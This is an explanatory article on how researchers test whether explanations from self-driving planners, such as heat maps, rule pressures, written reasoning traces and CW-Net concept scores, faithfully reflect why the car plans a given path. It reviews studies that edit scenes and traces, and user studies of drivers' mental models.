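Here $\tilde J_i$ is the rescaled penalty for breaking rule $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1 out of 100 and the overall score from 68.9 to 70.6. On the general validation scenes, the collision score also rose slightly, but the overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the car made less progress.

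To explain a path, the planner reports a "pressure" for each rule. This measures how strongly the rule's cost $J_i$ would respond to small changes in the finished path $X$. With $D$ numbers describing the path, it is based on

$$g_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\left\lVert\nabla_X J_i\right\rVert^2}$$

A high collision pressure means a small change to the path would considerably reduce the collision cost. Calculating all six pressures exactly took about 63 milliseconds, so the researchers trained an extra network to estimate them in about 8. The strongest pressure was the same by both methods in 71 to 72 per cent of cases.

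Ye and colleagues also checked whether the pressures were related to what happened next in the simulator. The rank correlation between the estimated pressures and the matching risks averaged about 0.2, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the pressures in time. The pressures therefore contain a little information about coming danger.

The larger problem is that pressure describes how a path conflicts with a rule, not why the planner produced that path. A car that stops well clear of an obstacle satisfies the collision rule, so its collision pressure can be close to zero even if the obstacle was the only reason it stopped. The six rules also don't include separate ones for traffic lights, emergency vehicles or an officer's signals. Ye and colleagues leave intervention tests to future work.

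### A car stops beside a fire engine

Suppose a car stops two metres to the side of a fire engine with flashing lights. Ahead are a stationary car and a red traffic light. The methods might display the following:

- **A heat map** highlights the flashing lights, which may mean only that they are a prominent part of the image.
- **An attention map** puts the stationary car first, as PlanT 2.0's attention often does with the vehicle ahead.
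- **Intermediate outputs** show boxes around the fire engine and the stationary car, next to a very short planned path.
- **A sparse autoencoder** lists active features that researchers have named "slow driving straight ahead" and "red light".
- **Rule pressures** are probably highest for progress, because the car is not moving along its route. The collision rule requires only half a metre when nothing is moving, so that pressure is close to zero.

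Each display is consistent with a stop caused by the fire engine, the traffic light or the car in front. Engineers can separate these causes by changing the scene. They should make the changes at the moment the planned path first included a stop, because once the car has stopped, a network like the one Codevilla and colleagues tested might stay still only because its speed is already zero.

| Change, with everything else fixed | If the plan is still to stop | If the plan is now to drive on |
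|---|---|---|
| Remove the fire engine | The other causes were enough | The fire engine was needed for this stop |
| Turn the traffic light green and remove the car in front | The fire engine may be enough by itself | The fire engine is not enough by itself |
| Make the second change and also remove the fire engine | Something else is stopping the car | The fire engine caused any stop that the second change left in place |
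| Make the second change and turn off the flashing lights | The lights are not needed | The lights made the difference |

The first test answers the question about this stop. If the car would have stopped anyway, the second and third tests show whether the fire engine would have stopped it on a clear road. An engineer could also replace the fire engine with a parked lorry of the same size to check whether the network responds to emergency vehicles or to any large obstacle.

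These changes are easy in a planner that works from a list of objects, because the engineer can delete an entry, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did. In a camera image, the engineer has to remove the fire engine along with its shadow and the reflections of its lights. The engineer could check whether the editing itself changes the plan by making a control edit, such as removing a parked car that should not matter.

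To trace the effect inside the network, the engineer could also keep the fire engine in the image but set one feature to the value it had when the fire engine was removed. If the plan then changed from stopping to driving on, that feature was necessary for the fire engine's effect. Motzkus and Bernhard similarly replaced features with their average values to measure the features' influence on the ratings.

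### Ordinary features in rare scenes

Researchers have named features mainly by studying ordinary traffic, and it is unclear whether the names still fit at an emergency scene. Suppose a feature is active whenever the car approaches a red traffic light. It might represent a signal to stop, or just a red glow above the road. Both descriptions fit ordinary scenes, but only a feature for red glow should be active when a fire engine flashes red beside a green light, or when an officer waves the car through a red one.

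Gagvani and colleagues left out 125 of their 384 features when they formed the groups, because each was active in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the 106,360 validation scenes. This was sensible, since correlations between rarely active features are unreliable. But it would also have excluded a feature that responded only to fire engines if it was active in fewer than about 530 scenes. The steering tests included rarer features, but the permitted image edits involved only traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs.

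The Waymo dataset they used has a category for special vehicles, where their planner's paths received an average rating of 8.08 out of 10. They did not analyse the planner's features separately for that category, so the rating does not show whether the planner responded to the special vehicles or would have planned much the same path without them.

A sparse autoencoder can also lose the information that matters most in a rare scene. Its training, like the planner's, minimises average error, and rare scenes contribute little to that average. Inserting an autoencoder into GTRS lowered the planner's score from 0.524 to 0.496 before Motzkus and Bernhard switched anything off, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the planner used. If that information distinguished a closed street from an ordinary queue, the list of features would look normal in both scenes.

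Researchers could check this by measuring the autoencoder's error on emergency scenes alone, then repeating the image edits and steering tests on those scenes. They would also have to let the planner drive, because all the tests by Gagvani and colleagues were open-loop. It is therefore unknown whether raising a braking feature would stop a car before it reached a hose across the road.

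## Models that state their reasons in words

Some newer driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down because a hose lies across the lane", before they output a path. A sentence is easier to read than a network's internal values, but it is a faithful explanation only if it affected the path. Researchers have begun to test this by changing the sentence and computing the path again. In the models tested so far, the path usually changes only a little.

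### From commentary to control

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the network that drives the car, from rationalisations, its term for post-hoc explanations. To train models to write both, the team built BDD-X, a dataset of 77 hours of dashcam video with about 26,000 described actions. Annotators watched the clips as if they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why.

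Kim and colleagues' driving network gave more weight to some parts of the image than to others. A second network wrote the explanations. For introspective explanations, the team trained it to concentrate on the same parts of the image. For rationalisations, it could draw on any part. Human judges accepted 66 per cent of the introspective explanations and 64 per cent of the rationalisations, a difference of five clips out of 250. So an explanation can seem right to a reader whether or not it has much to do with the driving network. The team also acknowledges that its training labels were themselves rationalisations, since observers wrote them, not the drivers.

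Wayve avoided that last problem in 2023 with LINGO-1. According to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*, expert drivers in Britain explained their actions aloud as they drove, saying, for instance, that they were slowing down for a car merging into their lane. Wayve trained a combination of its driving software and a language model on this commentary. The drivers presumably knew why they had slowed down, but a network trained on the same drives might slow down because of a different cue and still produce the driver's explanation.

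Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Google's Gemini, handled language and planning in one system and wrote the points of the car's planned path as text. This is slow, and Nvidia's later Alpamayo models use a faster method.

### Images, then words, then a path

A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes in camera images and produces a driving path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, describes one such model. The model receives the last two seconds of images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. An image encoder turns each picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process like words. The model then writes a reasoning trace of about 40 tokens. A separate decoder then starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into a series of accelerations and curves covering about six seconds.

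Call the images and motion $x$, the reasoning trace $c$ and the path $a$. The model's probability of producing a particular trace and path is

$$p(c,a\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid c,x)$$

The path depends on both $c$ and $x$. The decoder can use what the language model computed from the images as well as the sentence it wrote, so the sentence may have little or no effect on the path, even though the model writes it first.

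*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which information about the scene can reach the path only through the trace. The trace would then have to contain everything the car needs to steer. Forty tokens are enough to mention a fire hose, but hardly enough to give the exact positions of the hose, the kerb and every firefighter nearby.

### How Nvidia labelled causes

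The Nvidia team wanted better training labels than earlier datasets offered. Many older explanations were vague, advising the driver to be cautious, or gave irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. The team's own procedure works like this:

1. A program picks out a clip in which the car clearly does something, such as stopping for a red light. The labelling centres on a moment about half a second before the action begins.
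2. An annotator watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might affect the driving.
3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's decision from a fixed list.
4. The annotator writes a sentence that links the decision to causes noted in the second step.

People labelled roughly a tenth of the dataset's 700,000 clips, and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar method. In an automatic check, which agreed with human graders 92 per cent of the time, the new explanations scored more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form ones.

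This procedure keeps future events out of the explanation, but the annotator still starts from what the driver did and looks for a reason. For example, if a driver pulled over for a siren that the cameras could not record, the rules would let the annotator mark the cause as unobserved, but the annotator might be tempted to cite a parked van in the picture instead. A model trained on that explanation would learn to give the van as the reason.

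The fixed list contains 15 decisions. They include yielding to an emergency vehicle and pulling over, but not reversing out of a blocked street.

### What reinforcement learning added

A model trained only to imitate these labels could give causes that were not in the scene, or reasons that did not match the path it planned. The Nvidia team therefore used reinforcement learning to further train a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each scene, the model produced several traces and paths, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

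The score had up to three parts. A large language model graded the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program checked whether the trace and the path agreed about speeding up, slowing down and steering. A safety reward penalised dangerous paths.

| Training | Grade for reasons | Words agree with path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
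| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons improved its explanations but made them agree less with how it drove. The grading model never received the path, so a reasoning trace could get a perfect grade even if the car did something else. Even a perfect grade would show only that the trace matched the label, which someone had written after the fact.

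The agreement reward corrected the mismatch, but a model can earn it either by changing its path to fit its words or by changing its words to fit the path it was going to take anyway. The words would affect the driving only in the first case, and the agreement score is the same in both.

### Whether reasons improved the driving

The Nvidia team trained one model to output only paths and another to write its reasons before outputting a path. Writing reasons reduced the path error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on ordinary recordings, and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 13 per cent, on difficult ones. These errors are for the best of six proposed paths, a lenient measure.

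A third model wrote only the manoeuvre, such as slowing down or steering left, without giving a reason. Its error on the difficult recordings was 0.928 metres, so naming the action alone gave about half the improvement.

The team also tested the models in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The car left the road in 11 per cent of them when the model wrote reasons and 17 per cent when it did not, a fairly convincing difference. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent of scenes, which Nvidia describes as a 25 per cent reduction, but each figure is uncertain by two or three points. When the researchers counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents was almost the same for both models, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The model that wrote reasons also drove a real car through city streets without human intervention, though Nvidia does not say how far.

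Learning to explain may improve driving even if the car never writes an explanation on the road. The best evidence comes from nuReasoning, a dataset that Motional (2026) released on 8 September. The paper *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles, Boston and other American cities. A language model searched Motional's driving logs for difficult scenes, and experts confirmed about 82 per cent of its choices. An unusual object counted only if it changed what the car did, so a fire engine parked harmlessly on the far side of the road would not qualify. This rule excludes irrelevant scenes, but it could also exclude a scene in which the car should have reacted and did not.

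The clips have three kinds of label. Spatial labels give the positions and movements of nearby objects. Decision labels state what the car did and why. Counterfactual labels rate other actions the car could have taken as safe, unsafe or needlessly poor. Language models drafted the decision and counterfactual labels. Experts agreed with 85 per cent of the decision drafts and 76 per cent of the counterfactual drafts, then made corrections. The language model had the car's future path when it explained each decision. Huang and colleagues say that their labels do not recover what the driver intended.

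In the first experiments, training on the dataset greatly improved how well language models answered questions about driving. It also improved the paths planned by a vision-language-action model, even with the model's written output switched off, so a reasoning trace cannot have caused that improvement. Learning to produce the labels had presumably made the network's internal representation of the scene more useful for planning.

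### Agreement without causation

A model's written reasoning may match its driving without affecting it, just as a speedometer matches a car's speed but pushing the needle up does not make the car go faster. If a model writes "stop, there is a hose across the road" and plans to stop, something else, such as a stationary car in front, could have caused both. To test whether the sentence affects the plan, researchers have to replace it with "continue, the road is clear", leave the images alone, and compute a new path.

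In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated decision matches its path and whether the decision affects the path. AutoVLA, a research model, wrote that it would go left or right in 202 scenes from one dataset, and its path ended on the stated side in 187 of them, or 93 per cent. The researchers then replaced its stated decision with one from a different scene. Across the dataset, this moved the path by an average of 1.2 centimetres more than a harmless rewording did. One likely reason the words and the path agree is the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives with its images, since an instruction to turn left could determine both.

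Nvidia's models did much worse on the agreement test. Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, ended up on the side given in its explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what a coin toss would give. Some of the mismatches might come from the test itself. The explanations often describe a small swerve around an obstacle, and a car that swerves left and then returns to its lane can finish slightly to the right of where it began. But the researchers also found cases where the explanation plainly did not fit the path.

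### Editing the sentence

Manalu and colleagues edited the traces of four models in several ways. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one. Because any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. If $d$ is the average distance between the original path and the new one, the effect of an edit is

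$$\Delta=d_{\text{edit}}-d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

The table gives this effect in metres for three models on 349 real driving scenes. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
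| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed most when the researchers removed the text altogether, and much less when they changed the stated decision to a wrong one. Its training presumably included no empty traces, so the missing text itself may have disrupted the model. The edits were also milder for AutoVLA than for the Alpamayo models, because the researchers changed only the part of its long trace that states the action. The rest could still have pointed to the original decision. The path of ORION, the fourth model, barely changed when its stated decision was wrong.

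Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. It planned nearly the same path without the text, but a wrong sentence moved the path by about half a metre or more on average. The words could therefore influence the plan, but in normal use they mostly repeat what the decoder can already work out from the images.

Inserting a decision from another scene into the model's stated reasoning had about seven times as much effect on the path in Alpamayo-1.5 as in the version of Alpamayo-R1 that Nvidia released. The two share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which may have tied the path more closely to the words. This is a hopeful sign for Nvidia's approach, though it comes from a single pair of models.

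Even so, the effect is small compared with the change we would expect if the model followed the rewritten decisions. If a car travelling at 30 miles an hour had its trace changed from "continue" to "stop" and braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it would be 36 metres short of its original endpoint after six seconds. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres. Some of them called for only a small sideways movement, so the expected average shift is well below 36 metres, but the model can hardly have followed its new instructions fully in most scenes.

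In another test, the researchers edited the images instead of the words. They removed objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. In every case they examined, the new explanation no longer mentioned the missing object. This is good evidence that the models do not just recite stock reasons. But the planned path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but planned almost the same path. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

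### Other tests of the same link

For an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with explanations written by GPT-4.1. They retrained models with different information instead of editing the models' words. Leaving the explanations out of training barely affected the planned paths, but leaving out the car's motion and navigation instructions made them much worse. A model with neither images nor explanations planned at least as well as one with everything, much like the planners that scored well with blank cameras.

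Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasons and path in this study. It rewarded accurate paths and correctly formatted answers, but not agreement between the reasons and the path, which may be why the result differs from Nvidia's. Manalu and colleagues add that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one model uses the reasons it states. A model trained without explanations might learn another way to reach the same path.

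*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know which objects in a scene matter. At a fire, for example, a fire engine blocking the lane affects the car now, a firefighter on the pavement would affect it if they stepped into the road, and a van parked well out of the way has no effect. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences in ordinary traffic. Across 13 models, how well a model answered was almost unrelated to how accurately it planned paths (a correlation of −0.1). Because the models were few and their designs differed so much, this is weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them.

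The same team replaced Alpamayo-1.5's trace with several contradictory ones in only one scene, and the model's path did not change at all. This result is consistent with the larger study if the words affect the path in some scenes but not in others. The average of half a metre would then be misleading for both kinds of scene.

### Knowing what a fire hose is

Supporters of these models hope that language will help most in situations that rarely appear in driving recordings. A network trained only on driving may never have been shown a road flare, but a language model has learned from text and pictures that flares warn of danger and that firefighters lay hoses across streets. If it writes "flares ahead, the lane is closed", the path decoder only has to do what drivers do when a lane is closed, which it can learn from thousands of recorded roadworks.

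This is a good argument, and some results support it. Alpamayo-R1's explanations improved its results more on difficult recordings than on ordinary ones. Poutine, another model that writes out its reasoning, won Waymo's 2025 competition on rare driving scenes. But Poutine was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the written reasoning may not be why it won. Nvidia's figures for Alpamayo-R1 also do not separate emergencies from other difficult scenes.

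The argument also assumes that the knowledge affects the planned path. If it can do so only through the written sentence, it will have little effect when the decoder makes little use of that sentence. The knowledge might instead affect the path through the network's internal values, as seems to have happened in the nuReasoning experiment. The car could then respond to a flare without writing anything, and engineers would get better driving but no explanation they could trust.

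Training a language model to drive can also make it lose knowledge it had. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent of the *CausalDriveBench* questions correctly, while a general model with the same kind of language network answered 71 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 46 per cent. Some of the loss may come from formatting, because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. However, OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2 points below its general counterpart, so such a large loss is avoidable. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rewards used in training.

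Another danger is that a model's explanation may invent objects or leave them out. Before reinforcement learning, the small Alpamayo model described a construction site as a straightforward drive behind a red car and did not mention the barriers. Afterwards, it said it was moving right to avoid them. A model that overlooked a hose in the same way would give a fluent explanation even as it drove over the hose.

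Better automatic labels may not solve this soon. When Chembu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a leading general model at the time, identify what was influencing the car in each scene, human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of its answers. Most corrections were about whether something was a cause at all, and the model's usual mistake was to treat an irrelevant object as a cause. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have been partly to blame. A driving model trained on such labels without correction would learn the same mistakes.

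Writing a trace also takes time. On a powerful graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds to produce a trace and a path, compared with 29 milliseconds for a path alone. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about two metres in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is tolerable. If the trace were ten times as long and written at the same speed, the car would travel about 20 metres. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, concludes that wordy reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Short traces avoid the delay but leave less room to work through an unfamiliar scene, where reasoning ought to help most.

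*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that reasoning before acting helps weaker models but either makes no difference to stronger ones or makes them worse. The paper also tests the reverse order, in which the model decides first and gives its reasons afterwards, so the car does not have to wait for the text but the reasons are explicitly post-hoc.

A stronger link between words and driving would not always make a car safer. If the trace wrongly describes the road as clear, a car that follows it will drive towards the firefighters, while one that relies on its cameras may still stop. Even when neither the trace nor the path controls the other, engineers could compare them. If the trace reads "stop" and the path continues, a fallback layer could slow the car and call for remote help. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions such cross-checks as a possible benefit of written reasoning. They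 would catch disagreements between the words and the path, but not a hose that the model had missed in both.

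## Tests of whether explanations help people predict the car

A driving model can write "stop" and keep driving because it can plan its path from images without using the sentence it wrote. In September 2026, researchers at MIT and Motional published a design in *Nature* that prevents the planner from skipping the explanation. Their planner must choose its path from scores for named situations, such as "close to cyclist", and the car shows those scores to the person inside. The researchers tested whether the display improved people's mental models, the ideas of how the car works that they use to predict what it will do. People predicted the car's behavior better with the display, but the tests covered only one planner and no emergency scenes.

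### A planner that chooses by named situations

The concept layer came to driving from other fields. In medical imaging, for example, a doctor might propose "clustered brown dots" as a concept, and the network would have to base its diagnosis on that and similar features, according to Engineers Ireland's *Artificial intelligence researchers focus on improving models ability to explain predictions*. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used such a layer to predict a vehicle's control commands and to explain what drivers and vehicles did.

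Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described the MIT and Motional system, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), in a preprint titled *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They built it around a Motional planner trained by inverse reinforcement learning, so the planner scores candidate paths and follows the best one. The planner works from a list of detected objects, so it is not an end-to-end policy.

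In the original planner, a network turns each candidate path and its surroundings into a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and a final layer turns that list into a score. CW-Net puts a concept layer between the two. For a scene $s$ and a candidate path $\tau$, the calculation is

$$z_\tau=f(s,\tau),\qquad c_\tau=g(z_\tau),\qquad r_\tau=h(c_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the list of unnamed numbers and $c_\tau$ holds one score for each named situation. The new reward layer $h$ receives only $c_\tau$, and the car follows the path with the highest reward $r_\tau$. Two paths with the same scores in $c_\tau$ therefore get the same reward, however much their unnamed numbers differ.

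The researchers trained the concept layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to make the same choices as the planner it wraps, so that adding explanations would not make the driving worse. Motional reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent.

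Kenny and colleagues also built a post-hoc version, which displays concept scores but does not use them to choose a path. Only the version with the new reward layer can be called faithful by construction.

### Three surprises on a test track

The team put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car used an earlier experimental planner that Tomov said had "notable gaps". Those gaps made it a good planner to test, since an explanation is most useful when the car does something odd.

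In one test, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area for no obvious reason. The display showed a raised score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver repositioned the car relative to some parked cars, the score fell and the car drove on, as Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes. Moving the car also changed its angle and its view of everything else, so the test did not isolate the cause. According to the preprint, the car was using the post-hoc version, so the score had not determined the stop. The driver still learned how to get the car moving, which is the practical purpose of a mental model.

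In another test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. Tomov attributes the stop to a vehicle that the planner had "hallucinated" because of its training data.

Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but did not prove that the phantom vehicle was the cause. A more direct check would be to lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" score by hand, leave the other scores unchanged and see whether the planner then chose to drive on. CW-Net makes this check unusually easy because its reward layer uses only these scores.

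In the most important test, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped every time, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to receive data about cyclists. Later analysis found that the planner was choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and the fallback layer was braking in time to prevent it.

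The driver became more cautious around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause, which is a much better result than a general increase in trust. Someone who had watched only the car's movements would have had good reason to trust the planner, but that trust would have been mistaken.

The driver could learn only part of what had happened from the low score, though, because the concept layer explains how the planner ranks its paths, and a separate fallback layer had stopped the car. The driver could have learned more, and sooner, from a light that came on whenever the fallback layer took over. A low score can also mean that the concept layer missed something the planner does respond to. Repeated low scores at the same spot make a one-off error less likely, but a systematic error in the concept layer would also produce them.

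### What the online studies measured

Three incidents on a track cannot show how much explanations help people in general. The driver knew the car well, and the team had no comparison group of drivers who faced the same surprises without a display. The team therefore also ran online studies.

The number of participants differs between versions of the paper. The 2024 preprint reports a study of 120 people with an effect size of 1.58. A December 2025 revision reports 100 people and uses recordings from Las Vegas. For the *Nature* paper, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts in one study, and 99 people in a separate study of situational awareness, after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

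An effect size of 1.58 is very large if it is the usual standardised difference between two groups. If the scores in both groups also followed bell curves of equal spread, a random person who had explanations would outscore a random person who did not about 87 per cent of the time. But the 1.58 comes from the preprint's study and does not apply to the *Nature* result, which used a different set of people and recordings.

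In the study of 99 people, participants predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about its speed and steering, including during surprising events. Centrum.cz reports that explanations helped most when the car's actions contradicted people's first guess. This makes sense because almost anyone can predict routine actions, such as stopping for a red light, without an explanation.

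However, a person was driving the car in the Las Vegas recordings, so the concept scores cannot have caused its movements. A label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" also describes the road, and would help a viewer anticipate what any sensible driver was about to do. The participants may have predicted better because the labels drew their attention to things in the traffic, rather than because they learned how this planner worked.

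Researchers could separate these two effects by adding a group that gets the same kind of labels from ordinary perception software unconnected to the planner. If this group predicted just as well, the benefit would come from a good description of the scene. If people with CW-Net's labels did better, especially where the planner was wrong about the scene, then faithfulness itself would have helped. The cyclist test suggests that faithfulness can help, because perception software would have displayed "close to cyclist" and left the driver's mistaken belief uncorrected.

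### How often the labels are right

A concept layer can misread the road. Kenny and colleagues' preprint gives a recall of 77 per cent, which is the share of real cases that the layer finds, and a precision of 23 per cent, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. Out of 100 moments when a named situation was present, the layer would flag 77, but it would also give about 258 false alerts.

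MIT News says the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. This is hard to reconcile with the precision reported in the preprint, though the researchers may have improved the layer since 2024. The Rundown notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results still contain classification errors.

Low precision does less harm here than it would in a smoke alarm. The vehicle shown beside the cone did not exist, but it was the most useful thing on the display because the driver needed to know that the planner was ranking its paths as if a stopped vehicle were there. In the version with the new reward layer, a wrong score affects the choice of path in the same way as a right one, so the display can show accurately what the planner is responding to even when it is wrong about the street.

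Errors are harder to interpret in the post-hoc version. If the concept layer wrongly reports a stopped vehicle, the planner's internal numbers might represent one, or the layer might have decoded those numbers incorrectly. In the second case, the error would not affect the planner, but it would give the driver a false belief about the planner. Researchers cannot distinguish these errors by comparing the layer's reports with labels of what was on the road.

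### What "faithful" covers

Tomov claims that the explanations are faithful, writing that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it, and the car can report which one. The design guarantees that the planner's choice passes through the concept scores, but not that the highest score on the display was responsible for that choice.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the reward layer multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. The planner is choosing between two paths, one that continues and one that stops:

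| Concept | Weight | Score if it continues | Score if it stops | Push towards stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to another vehicle | −2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The highest score is for being close to another vehicle, and a driver glancing at the display would take that as the reason. But the score is the same for both paths, so it cannot have affected the choice between them. The whole difference comes from the lower score beneath it. In general, the contribution of concept $k$ to choosing path $A$ over path $B$ is

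$$w_k\,\bigl(c_{k,A}-c_{k,B}\bigr)$$

and a display of single scores leaves out the subtraction. Something like this can happen in practice. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case from their preprint because a concept had a high score there but was not the cause of what the car did. They were right to leave it out of their list of successes, but a driver on the road would have had no way of knowing which kind of case it was.

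The scores also don't show why a concept became active. In the cone test, the display showed that the planner was responding to a phantom vehicle, but not why. The cause could have been a shadow, the shape of the kerb or the position on the track. To repair the planner, an engineer would still have to find the cause by changing the scene piece by piece or probing the internal numbers. The display is still a good start, because it let the team stop investigating cones.

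A harder problem is leakage, in which concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. This can happen because each score has many possible values, while its name suggests a simple yes or no. Suppose the original planner slows down on wet roads, but "wet road" is not among the concepts. Because CW-Net is trained to copy the planner's choices, its concept layer might learn to output 0.68 for "approaching stopped vehicle" when a road is wet and 0.62 when it is dry. The reward layer could then learn to slow down at the higher number. The label would be about as accurate as before, but a passenger would be told about a stopped vehicle when the car had slowed because the road was wet.

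CW-Net's good driving makes this question more pressing. If scores for a set of named situations are enough to reproduce nearly everything a capable planner does, the engineers may have chosen the names very well, or the scores may carry a good deal of information beyond what the names describe. The engineers could test this by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, which removes most of the room for hidden information. A sharp drop in driving quality would suggest that the planner had been relying on the decimals. The engineers would have to allow for some drop even without hidden information, since "close" is a matter of degree.

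### An emergency with no name

The preprint's list of concepts contains none for emergency scenes. If a fire engine were parked across its lane, a car with CW-Net would probably report "approaching stopped vehicle". That would be true, and might well be the reason the car stopped, but it would not help the driver predict whether the car would wait, try to squeeze past or turn round.

The display might mislead the driver when there is a hose across the road. If no concept on the list fits the hose, all the scores could stay low, and the display would look the same as it does on an empty street. The driver who noticed the low cyclist score could do so only because the list had an entry for cyclists. Without an entry for hoses, there would be no low score to notice.

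Leakage could make the display misleading. A planner that had learned to stop for flares could pass that information through the concept layer only by raising the score for a different concept. The explanation would therefore be more likely to be wrong when the planner handled the scene well.

MIT News says the researchers could extend CW-Net to more concepts. Someone would have to label examples of each new situation, and the planner would have to receive the relevant input. That input was missing in the cyclist test, where CW-Net had a concept for cyclists but the planner received no data about them.

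Rarity would also make most alerts false. Suppose an ordinary concept applies in 1 per cent of moments. The preprint's precision and recall would then imply that the layer gives false alerts in about 2.6 per cent of the remaining moments. If a concept called "emergency crew at work" had the same error rates but applied in only 0.03 per cent of moments, the share of driving that Waymo kept for its collection of rare scenes, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. A driver would soon learn to ignore the alerts. The engineers could raise the threshold for an alert, but the layer would then miss more real emergencies.

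It might be better for the car to report when the named concepts do not account for the scene. CW-Net learns to copy the original planner, so engineers could run both and compare their choices. Where they disagree, the original planner is probably responding to something the concept layer failed to pass on, and the car could display "unfamiliar situation" instead of a confident label. The comparison would not catch a hose that both had missed.

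### Trust, takeovers and attention

A display can raise people's trust without helping them predict what the car will do, which is dangerous if the car is about to make a mistake. Judges in Kim and colleagues' 2018 study accepted post-hoc explanations about as readily as ones tied to the driving network. An uninformative but plausible reason, such as "slowing for traffic", fits so many situations that it will rarely look wrong.

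For this reason, asking people how much they trust the car is a poor test of an explanation. A good explanation should lower their trust when the planner is about to fail, as it did with the cyclist. A trial could include a group whose display shows concept scores from a different drive. If these people trusted the car as much as the group with the real scores, the mere presence of a display would be reassuring them. If they also predicted the car's behavior just as accurately, the real scores would not be helping people predict it.

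Predicting the car better does not necessarily make drivers better at taking over. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a takeover as starting with a request from the car, after which the driver takes the controls and carries out a manoeuvre. If the planner ignores cyclists, nothing triggers that request. In simulators, warning displays have helped drivers with such silent failures, apparently by making them more aware of the situation, so a continuous concept display might help too. The CW-Net studies do not settle this, because most participants watched recordings and could not take over.

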